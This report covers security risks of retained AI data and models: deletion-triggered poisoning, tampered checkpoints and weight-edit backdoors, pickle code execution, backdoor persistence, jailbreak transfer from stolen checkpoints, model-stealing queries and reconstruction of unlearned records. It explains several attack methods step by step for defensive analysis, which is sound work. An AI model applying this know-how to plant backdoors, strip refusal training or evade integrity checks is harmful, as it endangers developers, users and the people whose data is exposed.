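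### Withdrawn datasets that people still use

Deleting a public dataset at its source doesn't delete the copies. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) followed two image collections after their creators took them down in April 2019: MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of faces, and DukeMTMC, which contained video of people walking past several cameras. Critics had objected to how the creators gathered the images and how others used them.

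The full MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two sites. Five derived datasets also contained its original images, and 20 code repositories offered models trained on it. The researchers couldn't find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but two derived datasets still had images from it. They checked about a fifth of the papers that cited each collection or its derivatives, and found that papers published in 2020 had used MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative 54 times and DukeMTMC or a derivative 73 times.

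In a blog post, Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, counted 135 papers that used the DukeMTMC dataset, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. A derived dataset may have a different name and cropped or relabelled images. Cropping an image changes its hash, so a developer that checks its files against the hashes of a withdrawn dataset would miss the cropped images. A provenance record that names the parent dataset would work better, if everyone who made a new version had kept one.

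The creators' silence probably made things worse. The MS-Celeb-1M website showed only filler text, and Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed the data because the research challenge was over. Someone who already had a copy could easily have missed that there was a problem.

Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports only four GitHub projects still using it in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. The later team used a different search method, which may explain part of the drop.

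These collections show how badly recalls work, though none was withdrawn because of poisoning. A publisher that found a backdoor in a popular dataset would need to recall it. Doubts about quality don't necessarily stop reuse either. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes health data with thousands of duplicated patient records. When critics raised this, an author who had used the data replied that 25 other articles had used it too.

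This risk arises because thousands of people outside the publisher's control keep copies of the data. A developer can deal with its own copies by checking, before each reuse, whether the source has been withdrawn and why.

### When a deletion request sets off the attack

In all of these cases, removing bad data would help. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Poison*, built an attack in which removing data causes the damage. It has four steps:

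1. The attacker adds two small groups of examples to the training data: poison, and camouflage that cancels the poison's effect.
2. The developer trains a model on everything. The model behaves normally and passes its tests.
3. The attacker asks the developer to delete the camouflage, as privacy law may allow.
4. The developer removes it and retrains on the rest. Nothing now cancels the poison, and the new model makes the mistake the attacker planned.

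The cancelling is easiest to see in a model that sorts items into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Training adjusts the model to minimize a quantity called the loss. If an example x with label y adds −y × f(x) to the loss, where f(x) is the model's score, then the same example with the opposite label adds +y × f(x). The two terms add up to zero, so the model trains as if neither example were there. Once the second copy is removed, the first has its full effect.

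A reviewer would easily spot the same picture with two opposite labels, so the researchers usually gave each image its correct label and changed its pixels so slightly that a person would barely notice. They calculated the changes so that training on the poison would push the model towards the wrong answer for one chosen picture, and training on the camouflage would push it back.

The researchers tested this attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, using about 300 poisoned and 300 camouflage images. In trials where the poison worked alone, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time for four types of neural network and about 30% for two others. An attacker can test the attack on a private copy first and submit only a version that works. The attack was less reliable with larger images, and the researchers had to change about 13% of the training data.

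The models were small image classifiers, and the attacker needed detailed information about how the model responded to new examples. Later work has relaxed some of these limits. *ReVeil* (2025) describes a version that needs no access to the provider's model, and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes one that hides a backdoor while keeping every label correct. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) studies a related attack through deletion requests and reports that none of the passive poison detectors tested on CIFAR-10 caught the attacker's examples.

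The attack needs both a deletion request and a corpus that the developer has kept, because the poisoned data has to be in the corpus when retraining starts. The attack isn't a good reason to refuse deletion requests. A developer can test the retrained model as carefully as the first one and check what other data came from the person who made the request, although an attacker could use several accounts.

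Deleting each record when it reaches a certain age could be riskier than deleting a whole dataset on schedule, which would remove the poison and the camouflage together. An attacker could submit the camouflage a few months before the poison, then wait for the developer to delete the camouflage and retrain. Di and colleagues didn't test that version, but it follows the same four steps without anyone having to send a deletion request.

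## Can a stored checkpoint or backup be tampered with and brought back into use?

Yes, anyone who can write to the storage can alter a checkpoint. Researchers have planted backdoors in models with very small edits. The risk depends on which old files the developer still loads. Publicly known attacks of this kind are very rare.

### When developers reload old checkpoints

Teams reload checkpoints on four main occasions. Their usual checks at each one are mostly meant to catch accidents.

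| Occasion | What the team usually checks | What it usually assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming an interrupted run | The files load and the training loss continues from where it stopped | Nobody else has written to the folder |
| Rolling back after a fault | The fault is gone | The older copy is healthy |
| Starting a new fine-tune | The base model's test scores look right | The file matches its label |
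| Restoring after an attack | The backup is complete and older than the known break-in | The intruder didn't get in earlier |

A file damaged by accident usually fails to load or gives obviously worse results, but an attacker will try to plant a behaviour without changing anything else. Restoring a backup assumes it was made before the intruder got in, which is a safer assumption if the backups go back a long way.

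### Small edits to the weights

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited an 8-billion-parameter model built to carry out tasks on a computer. They changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons (small computing units) in one layer, choosing ones that did almost nothing in normal use. The edited model predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it.

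A 27-billion-parameter model was harder to edit. The attack worked 51% of the time when the researchers prepared it with 23 examples, and 84% of the time with about 2,400. The original model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks and two edited versions completed 37 each, a difference that a team comparing the scores could easily attribute to chance. The success rates come from recorded sessions, though, and the researchers didn't test whether the models would carry out the whole attack in live use.

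Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.8 billion parameters. The edit took under six minutes and made the model print a short marker, with almost no effect on its predictions for eight ordinary prompts. The side effects were about 61,000 times larger on the much smaller GPT-2, so such edits don't always stay hidden.

### Files that run code when someone loads them

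An attacker can also hide code in a checkpoint file without changing the weights. Python programs often save data in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can call functions, so opening a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's code before anyone uses the model. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists the standard save function in PyTorch, a popular training library, among those with this weakness.

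The safetensors format is an alternative that stores only arrays of numbers and a header with each array's name, type and shape. The file contains no executable code, so loading it can't run code hidden by an attacker, but the weights can still be backdoored.

Malicious code affects the machine that loads the file and can steal any passwords or keys stored there. A malware scan might find it, but would not find altered weights, which affect the model's behaviour wherever it runs, perhaps months later.

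*PickleBall* (2025) reports that people who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version for older software. Hugging Face repositories that offered both versions had 1.7 billion downloads a month. If nobody still needs the pickle version, deleting it removes one way to run hidden code.

Other files in a checkpoint can have the same weakness. To resume a run exactly, training software also saves a file containing the state of its random-number generator. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-1839*, an entry in a public list of software flaws, Hugging Face's Trainer tool loaded this file unsafely with older versions of PyTorch. Someone who resumed from a tampered checkpoint could have run an attacker's code, even if the weights were in safetensors. Version 5.0.0rc3 fixed the flaw.

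In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes security exercises in which an IBM team used stolen credentials to replace clients' stored models on two cloud platforms. The replacements contained code that ran when someone deployed them.

Datasets can also carry code. In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines by exploiting two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. One was a loader that could run code from outside, and the other was in how the software handled a dataset's configuration. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but the incident is still a reason to process an archived dataset on an isolated machine, even if it looks like plain data.

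### Does planted behaviour survive further training?

Fine-tuning an old checkpoint may not remove a backdoor. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors they had fine-tuned into models survived safety training, but newer results are mixed.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made small models refuse to answer, then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task. The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after this fine-tuning.

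| How the team planted the backdoor | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples with a simple trigger | 100% → 70% | 87% → 4% | 46% → 0% |
| Direct edits to the weights | 69% → 48% | 49% → 53% | 53% → 54% |
| Poisoned examples with a trigger designed to last | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

After a second round of training on maths and programming, the triggers designed to last still worked 99–100% of the time. That round also included clean examples of the original task, which helped preserve the backdoor. Without them, the triggers' success rate in the largest model fell to 67%.

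Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on a corpus that was 0.1% poison. They then turned the models into computer-using agents in three stages without poisoned data: fine-tuning on sample answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and reinforcement learning.

When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a normal request, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%, from the largest model to the smallest. The largest model's rate with the ordinary trigger was 92.0% after the first stage, so the other two stages did not weaken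 the backdoor.

By contrast, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Both teams took their DPO examples from the same public collection of safety data, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. The results probably differ because the backdoor that disappeared made the model comply with such requests, while the one that survived made it write a computer command.

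Souly and colleagues also weakened their English-to-German backdoor by training directly against it. They fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training cut it to close to zero in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. A developer that doesn't know what an attacker planted can't easily write examples like these.

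Training a model on an unrelated task is a less reliable way to remove a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), fine-tuning a model to sort news articles cut a backdoor's success rate to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so its accuracy did not help reveal the backdoor.

Some backdoors appear only after further training. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists attacks designed to work this way. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the base models rarely wrote the command because they hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. A developer that tests an archived base model should therefore test it again after fine-tuning.

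All the models of known size in these experiments are small by current standards. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived better in larger models, but Cui and colleagues found that simple backdoors faded more in the two larger models they tested. It isn't clear which result would hold for the largest models in use today.

### What hashes and signatures can prove

RAND recommends checking stored weights with hashes and digital signatures. A developer could do this in four steps:

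1. Hash every file in the checkpoint as soon as the training software saves it.
2. Store the hashes on a separate system that the checkpoint store's administrators can't change.
3. Sign the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature, but can't forge one.
4. Before loading the checkpoint, hash the files again, compare the results with the list and check the signature. If anything differs, don't load it.

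The hashes need separate storage because an intruder who can replace a checkpoint can also replace a hash stored beside it. For the same reason, Tanveer warns against trusting a checksum that comes with a suspicious file. Signing makes a replaced hash easier to detect, as long as the intruder can't use the private key. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a widely used signing system, signs a short hash of the content.

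A shared standard for signing models already exists. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but users have to set up the signature checks themselves. One available tool checks the signature before a model server starts. An automatic check like this is more reliable than a written rule, because staff may skip a manual step when restarting an expensive run.

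A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that signing only the weights still let an attacker change the templates and configuration files that affect how a model runs. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs stopped the attack.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) raises a similar problem with quantized models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. Quantization changes the files, so the original signature no longer matches, and the developer has to sign the quantized version separately.

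A valid signature also doesn't help if the model was poisoned before it was signed. Suppose a developer trains a model in March on a corpus containing 250 poisoned documents, then signs the finished checkpoint in April. When an engineer restores it from a backup two years later, the signature is valid because nobody has changed the file, but the backdoor is still there. The check would have failed if an intruder had edited the file after April. Zeng and colleagues point out that a signature can show who signed a model and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is safe.

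An employee who edits the weights just before signing would get the same result. Signing each checkpoint as soon as it is saved leaves less time for such edits.

### Testing a checkpoint before reuse

A developer can ask a restored model a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with those recorded when the model was new. This catches broad changes but, like other ordinary tests, tends to miss backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

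Inspecting a checkpoint's weights can help detect tampering. With a trusted copy of the same checkpoint, software can find every changed number. Without that copy, it has to look for unusual patterns. Zeng and colleagues' detector flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. At that false-alarm rate, scanning the 523 checkpoints from Lablup's run would wrongly flag about 50 if all of them were clean.

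The researchers also asked two AI models to inspect checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited ones but reached no verdict on almost all the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean checkpoints but also 41% of the edited ones. Tanveer's scanner identified four of five backdoored models, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it couldn't be used to approve a model.

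Another scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The poisoned models had backdoors with a fixed output, and the method may miss triggers that depend on context. Since a backdoor could get past all of these tests, it makes sense to limit which files and commands a restored model can use.

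### How realistic is the attack?

The closest known case is at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance confirmed an intern had interfered with its model training. According to Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, ByteDance said the incident hadn't affected the project or its business.

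People Matters reports that ByteDance later made more detailed allegations, accusing the intern of planting a backdoor in checkpoints saved in an unsafe format and of altering colleagues' weights. These claims come from one side of a dispute and concern work in progress in June and July 2024. Even if they are true, they don't show that anyone tampered with an old archive.

Old checkpoints are often poor targets for tampering because the attacker has to wait for someone to load the file, which may never happen. Most of Lablup's checkpoints were probably never needed again. By contrast, the attackers who tampered with LiteLLM and Cursor's extension marketplace in 2026 chose software that people would install within hours.

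Some stored models are much better targets for tampering than others, such as a base model that several teams fine-tune or the backup a company plans to restore after an attack. Deleting hundreds of unused checkpoints would leave less to steal but would do little to prevent tampering if these few files stayed poorly protected.

Few cases are known, perhaps partly because tampering is hard to detect. A developer that never recorded hashes of its checkpoints may be unable to tell that one has changed. Tampering also requires less skill than it used to. Zeng and colleagues say an AI coding agent discovered the main idea behind their attack by itself in February 2026. An attacker still needs permission to change the stored files, which a leaked token like Microsoft's can provide.

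## What does a thief gain from an old checkpoint?

A thief who copies a checkpoint can run the model privately, without fees or supervision by the developer. Old checkpoints are usually worth less than new ones, because free models tend to catch up within a year. But an old checkpoint may still be valuable if it has no safety training, contains private data or is closely related to a model in use.

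A thief gains mostly by avoiding the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, but may be able to work that out from the weights.

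A rival company may want the training methods, while a criminal may want a model that never refuses. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, told VentureBeat in 2023 that the company worried much more about dangerous people getting its model than about losing intellectual property.

| Stored item | What a thief gets | What happens to its value |
|---|---|---|
| Current released model | All its abilities, without the developer's monitoring | Falls as free models catch up |
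| Base version before safety training | Similar knowledge and few refusals, but it needs more training to follow instructions | Falls, but more slowly if current models are built on it |
| Variant with refusals reduced for testing | The released model's abilities, ready to use for harm | Falls, except for dangerous skills that free models lack |
| Unreleased prototype | Possibly abilities and methods that no outsider has | High until something similar comes out, or low if the experiment failed |
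| Retired model | Abilities that a free model may already match | Mostly gone, apart from any private data |
| Mid-training save with optimizer state | A weaker model that is convenient to keep training | Falls once the finished model exists |

### Why a version without safety training can be worth more

A developer protects a released model by training it to refuse harmful requests and by running it on servers where the developer can filter answers, watch for misuse and ban users. A thief who runs the weights on private machines avoids all the server protections, whichever version was stolen, and faces only the refusal training, which is part of the weights.

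Someone who has a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's testers didn't need to do this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights. It occasionally refused a hacking task, but they got past this by asking again a few times.

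So a version without safety training mainly saves the thief some work. It may also give better answers than a jailbroken model, which is one that has been prompted into doing something its safety training should prevent. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) cites earlier work showing that jailbreaks can make a model much less capable.

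The refusal-reduced variant is more convenient for a thief than the base version. A base model has learned to continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions until someone fine-tunes it. Refusal-reduced variants can already follow instructions, because developers make them to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests. That might save an expert a few days of work, but a criminal who doesn't know how to fine-tune a model could find the base version useless.

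### What optimizer state adds

Optimizer state helps a thief continue a training run from where it stopped. At each step, training calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how changing that weight would affect the model's errors. The two running averages that the Adam optimizer stores are m, of recent gradients, and v, of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, it changes each weight by:

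learning rate × m / √v

Without the averages m and v, the first steps after a restart may be badly sized and could damage the model. But a thief can rebuild both by starting with empty averages and a very low learning rate, then raising the rate as the averages fill up. Each average covers roughly the last 1 / (1 − β) steps, where β is a setting between 0 and 1. That is 20 steps if β is 0.95 and 1,000 steps if it is 0.999, a small part of a run of several hundred thousand steps.

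Taking the optimizer state also means stealing much more data, since a full checkpoint is about seven times the size of the weights alone. Fine-tuning usually starts with a fresh optimizer, so a thief who only wants to remove refusals or teach the model a new task doesn't need the old state. The optimizer state is most useful to a rival lab or a government that has the computers, data and software to continue a large training run.

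### Using a relative to attack the current model

Someone looking for weaknesses in a live model has to send it prompts, and the developer may notice and close the account. With a stolen checkpoint related to that model, an attacker can test millions of prompts in private and then try the successful ones on the live model. Recent measurements of how often those prompts also work on the live model vary widely.

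Jailbreaks transfer at high rates from a model to its own fine-tuned versions. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight open chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, for five different tasks. With the strongest attack, jailbreaks made on the parent worked on its fine-tuned versions 63–89% of the time, depending on the parent. With an older standard attack, the range was 9–40%. In a separate test, the strongest attack still worked 54–76% of the time on fine-tuned versions that had also been trained on human preferences.

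Attacks carry over less well between model generations. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models. Attacks produced harmful answers 12.3–33.7% of the time on the generation they were made for, but 1.4–7.9% of the time on the others. This is probably because a new generation usually comes from a new training run, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's weights. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with small changes, but gives no rates.

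Even when the exact prompts that worked on an old model fail on a newer one, an attacker may learn from the old model which kinds of attack to try. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found that GPT models tended to be weak against the same kinds of attack, with a correlation of around 0.9. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compared a released model called Laya with a fine-tuned copy and found a correlation of 0.95 across 45 types of attack. Attacks still succeeded less often on the copy, at an average rate of 31.2% against 55.8% for the original. Adding examples of the attacks to the copy's training data cut the success rate of differently worded attacks from 36.8% to 3.6%, so a developer can remove much of the attacker's advantage.

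An attacker may not need a model related to the target. Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks made on a parent model unrelated to the target often worked more than 60% of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, including those from other companies. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the most robust models in the test, so an average attack would probably transfer less well.

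Someone with ordinary access to a model can also build a substitute for it. Angell and colleagues compared 20 open models and found that strong jailbreaks carried over better between models that represented text in similar ways. They then trained one model to imitate another's harmless answers, which made jailbreaks developed on the imitator work better on the original.

A thief can use a stolen checkpoint to prepare an attack on a related live model, though there are other ways to prepare one. The checkpoint is probably most useful when the live model was fine-tuned from it. If a developer still builds its products on a base model from 2024, for example, that old checkpoint is closely related to all of them. A chat model from a generation the developer has since replaced is likely to help much less.

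### Stealing part of a model that is still in service

A thief can also learn about an old model by sending it queries, without access to the stored file. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to two of OpenAI's older models, ada and babbage, with the company's permission. They recovered the final layer of ada for about $4 and of babbage for about $12. They also found each model's width, which is how many numbers it passes to that layer. The width was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage.

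The final layer, W, turns those h internal numbers, g, into a score for every token the model might write next, so the list of scores is W × g. There are far more possible tokens than internal numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. After more than h different prompts, each new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists gives h, and the same data gives W multiplied by an unknown h × h table of numbers.

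The recovered layer can't generate text without the rest of the model, and the researchers saw no immediate practical use for it. They also saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width and estimated that recovering the final layer would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

The attack used two features of OpenAI's service. Customers could raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, and they could see the probabilities of the most likely ones. After the researchers reported the problem, Google and OpenAI limited the use of the two features together, which made the attack much more expensive. OpenAI made its change on March 3, 2024, according to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI had deprecated ada and babbage by the time the paper came out, and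 the researchers considered it harmless to publish the two models' widths.

This risk comes from keeping an old model in service, not from keeping its weights in storage. Taking ada out of service would have stopped the attack even if OpenAI had kept the weights, but deleting a backup would not have stopped it while customers could still query the model. Someone who broke into the storage, however, could have copied every layer whether or not the model was in service. The attack also worked on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from November 2023, so the age of the models was not the cause. An old service is riskier than a new one only if it still offers features that the developer has restricted elsewhere.

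### How quickly the value fades

A stolen model loses much of its value once anyone can download an equally good one. When someone leaked Meta's first Llama model in March 2023, the people who had copies kept their advantage for about four months, until Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, in July.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones now range from about four to ten months. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives one estimate for overall ability and one for hacking. AISI has also measured the gap in hacking skills. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on tests with public questions and tests with private ones.

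| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

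The longer estimates may better reflect the gap in real use. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about two months behind. CAISI included tests with unpublished questions, which a developer can't prepare for, and found a gap of about eight months.

If these gaps hold, a model that led the field on release loses most of its general advantage within a year. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. By June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 had got as far as Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated attack on a company network. At advertised prices, a long test run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. A criminal who wanted that level of hacking skill in June had little reason to steal Opus 4.5.

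Several things could keep an old checkpoint valuable for longer:

- **Dangerous skills.** An average can hide one field in which a closed model stays far ahead. Hacking is a poor example, because open models are already strong at it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. AISI warns that its results can't be applied to other skills, so they give no estimate for biology.
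- **Trade secrets.** Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A developer may use the same method in several generations, so it can stay secret and useful after the model itself is out of date. This value fades too. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.
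- **Private data.** A medical record that a model has memorized may be just as sensitive ten years later.

An unreleased prototype can also keep its value longer than its age suggests. The published gaps between closed and free models start at the closed model's release, but a prototype may be ahead of anything released. If a developer shelves a strong model because it is too dangerous to sell, the checkpoint could still be ahead of every free model a year later. A prototype dropped for poor performance may be worth very little.

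### When deleting the archive changes little

The main objection to deleting old checkpoints for security is that a thief can try to steal the production copies instead. Customers expect a model in service to respond at any time, and RAND notes that this limits how far a developer can isolate it. Its weights have to be on machines that handle outside requests, often in several data centres, while a restricted archive can be offline for months.

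Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing a model from production and a 0.2% chance of stealing it from the archive. If the two risks are independent, the chance that the model is stolen in a given year is about 2.2%. Deleting the archived copy lowers it only to 2%, so the developer would gain more by improving security in production.

The objection holds when the archive is better protected than the models in service and contains nothing more valuable. It also holds for a model whose weights are already public, since a thief can download them.

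A thief gains more from an archive when it holds something that production doesn't. If the only copy of a model variant that refuses fewer requests is in the archive, deleting it cuts the risk of that variant being stolen from 0.2% a year to zero. The same is true of a shelved prototype or a retired model that memorized private data. The benefit of deleting each file then depends on how much harm a thief could do with it.

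Many old checkpoints aren't in a restricted archive. Lablup's were accumulating on storage shared by the whole cluster, and the Microsoft backups were in an account that anyone with the link could open. If the old copy and the production copy each have a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the combined risk is almost 4%, and deleting the old copy cuts it roughly in half. The old copy may even be easier to steal, because engineers often need to be able to copy checkpoints in a research folder, whereas serving software can use a model's weights without letting staff copy the whole file.

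## What training data can be recovered from stored models?

A stored model can reveal parts of its training data even after the developer deletes that data. An attacker usually recovers only scattered passages. An attacker with two versions of a model, one trained with a certain record and one without it, can often recover more. Developers create such pairs when they retrain a model to remove someone's data and then keep the old version.

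### What stays in the model when the corpus is gone

A language model learns to predict the next token of its training text. It picks up only general patterns from most of that text, but it can also memorize a passage, which means it can continue the passage word for word. The memorized text stays in the model's weights. Memorization is more likely if the model trains on the same passage many times.

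Deleting the corpus still helps, because the weights can hold only a small part of it word for word. At four characters per token, the Olmo 3 training mix is roughly 24 terabytes of text. The weights of the family's 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 GB, less than 0.3% of that. The part they hold could still easily include one person's address.

Researchers measure memorization by giving a model the start of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on BBC news articles. When given the first half of a sentence from its training data, the model completed the sentence in full 38.4% of the time. A copy trained without those sentences did so 1.3% of the time, so guessing explains very little of the result. The rates for training sentences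 were 9.3% on invented author biographies and 5.0% on biology papers.

These rates come from small fine-tuning datasets. The news articles had about 2.4 million tokens, and training made two passes over them. A base model trained on trillions of tokens would probably reproduce a much smaller share of its corpus. An old model fine-tuned on one clinic's notes may therefore be a bigger privacy risk than a much larger base model. The attacker also had the first half of each sentence, which a thief with a stolen checkpoint may not have.

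### Why a second version reveals more

Deleting a record can expose it. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) explains how, using a sum similar to this one. Suppose a company publishes the total pay of its 50 employees, £2,000,000. One employee asks to be left out, and the company publishes a new total of £1,958,000 for the other 49. Neither total reveals much about anyone on its own, but subtracting one from the other shows that this employee earns £42,000.

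A record can still be exposed after a developer removes it from a model. In exact unlearning, the developer retrains the model from scratch without the record. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead, which takes less computation but may leave traces. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2025) reports that an auditing method could still detect supposedly unlearned texts with very high confidence. Exact unlearning avoids that problem because the new model was never trained on the record. But if the old model is kept, someone with access to both can compare them for clues about what the developer removed.

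Gao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell which of two records a developer had removed. The attacker ran both records through the versions of the model from before and after the removal, then picked the record whose prediction error had grown more. For linear regression, the attacker was right 99.8% of the time on two small datasets, one of house prices and one of diabetes patients. For small neural networks, the attacker was right 80.4% and 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

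### Recovering a record from linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number, such as income, by multiplying each feature of a record by a weight and adding the results. It is simple enough to show exactly how an attacker can recover the removed record.

Let X be the table of training records, with one row per person, and y the column of known outcomes. X' is X with its rows and columns swapped. The best weights, b, satisfy the equation X'X b = X'y. Let b₁ be the weights before one record, x, with outcome r, is removed, and b₂ the weights after.

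1. With the record, X'X b₁ = X'y.
2. Without it, (X'X − xx') b₂ = X'y − r x.
3. Moving the xx' term to the right gives X'X b₂ = X'y − (r − x'b₂) x.
4. Subtracting line 3 from line 1 gives X'X (b₁ − b₂) = (r − x'b₂) x.

The bracketed term on the right, r − x'b₂, is the new model's error on the removed record. This error is a single number, so the shift in the weights, b₁ − b₂, is that number times (X'X)⁻¹x. An attacker who multiplies the shift by X'X gets a multiple of x, which has the right proportions between the features but not necessarily the right size.

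Take a model with two features, where X'X has 100 and 25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the shift is (0.01, 0.08). Multiplying gives:

- first feature: 100 × 0.01 = 1
- second feature: 25 × 0.08 = 2

The removed record is therefore a multiple of (1, 2), such as (1, 2) itself, (2, 4) or (10, 20). Most regressions include a constant feature that equals 1 in every record. If the first feature is that constant, the record must be (1, 2). If the shift had been three times as large, the result would have been (3, 6), and dividing by its first entry, 3, would have given the same record.

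If the new model predicts the removed person's outcome perfectly, the weights don't change and the attacker learns nothing. The method works best on people whose outcomes the model predicts badly without their data, who are often unusual.

The attacker normally doesn't know X'X, because it is calculated from the private data. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, estimate it from public records of similar people. If the public table has more or fewer rows than the private one, the whole estimate will be too large or too small, but setting the constant feature to 1 corrects for that. Other errors remain. If the estimate in the example had 27 instead of 25, the second feature would be 2.16 instead of 2.

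The researchers trained models to predict income using 2018 US census survey data from three states. They removed one person at a time, fully retrained the model and tried to rebuild the missing record using both versions. They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the values in two records are in exactly the same proportions. The results, reported as curves rather than a single success rate, show almost perfect reconstruction in all three states. When the researchers had only one version of such a model, a strong membership inference attack did little better than guessing whether a person was in the training data.

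The method also works, though less exactly, on models with no exact formula for the best weights. For these models, the shift in weights is approximately the removed example's gradient multiplied by a matrix that the attacker can again estimate from public data. Bertran and colleagues used this to rebuild recognizable images of digits, clothes and everyday objects. Against one type of income classifier, the method only matched a simpler one that picks the public record whose prediction changed most.

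These conditions favour an attacker. The researchers made the "public" data by splitting each dataset in half, so it closely matched the private half. The models were also basic, and those that classified everyday objects were right on only 40–50% of new images.

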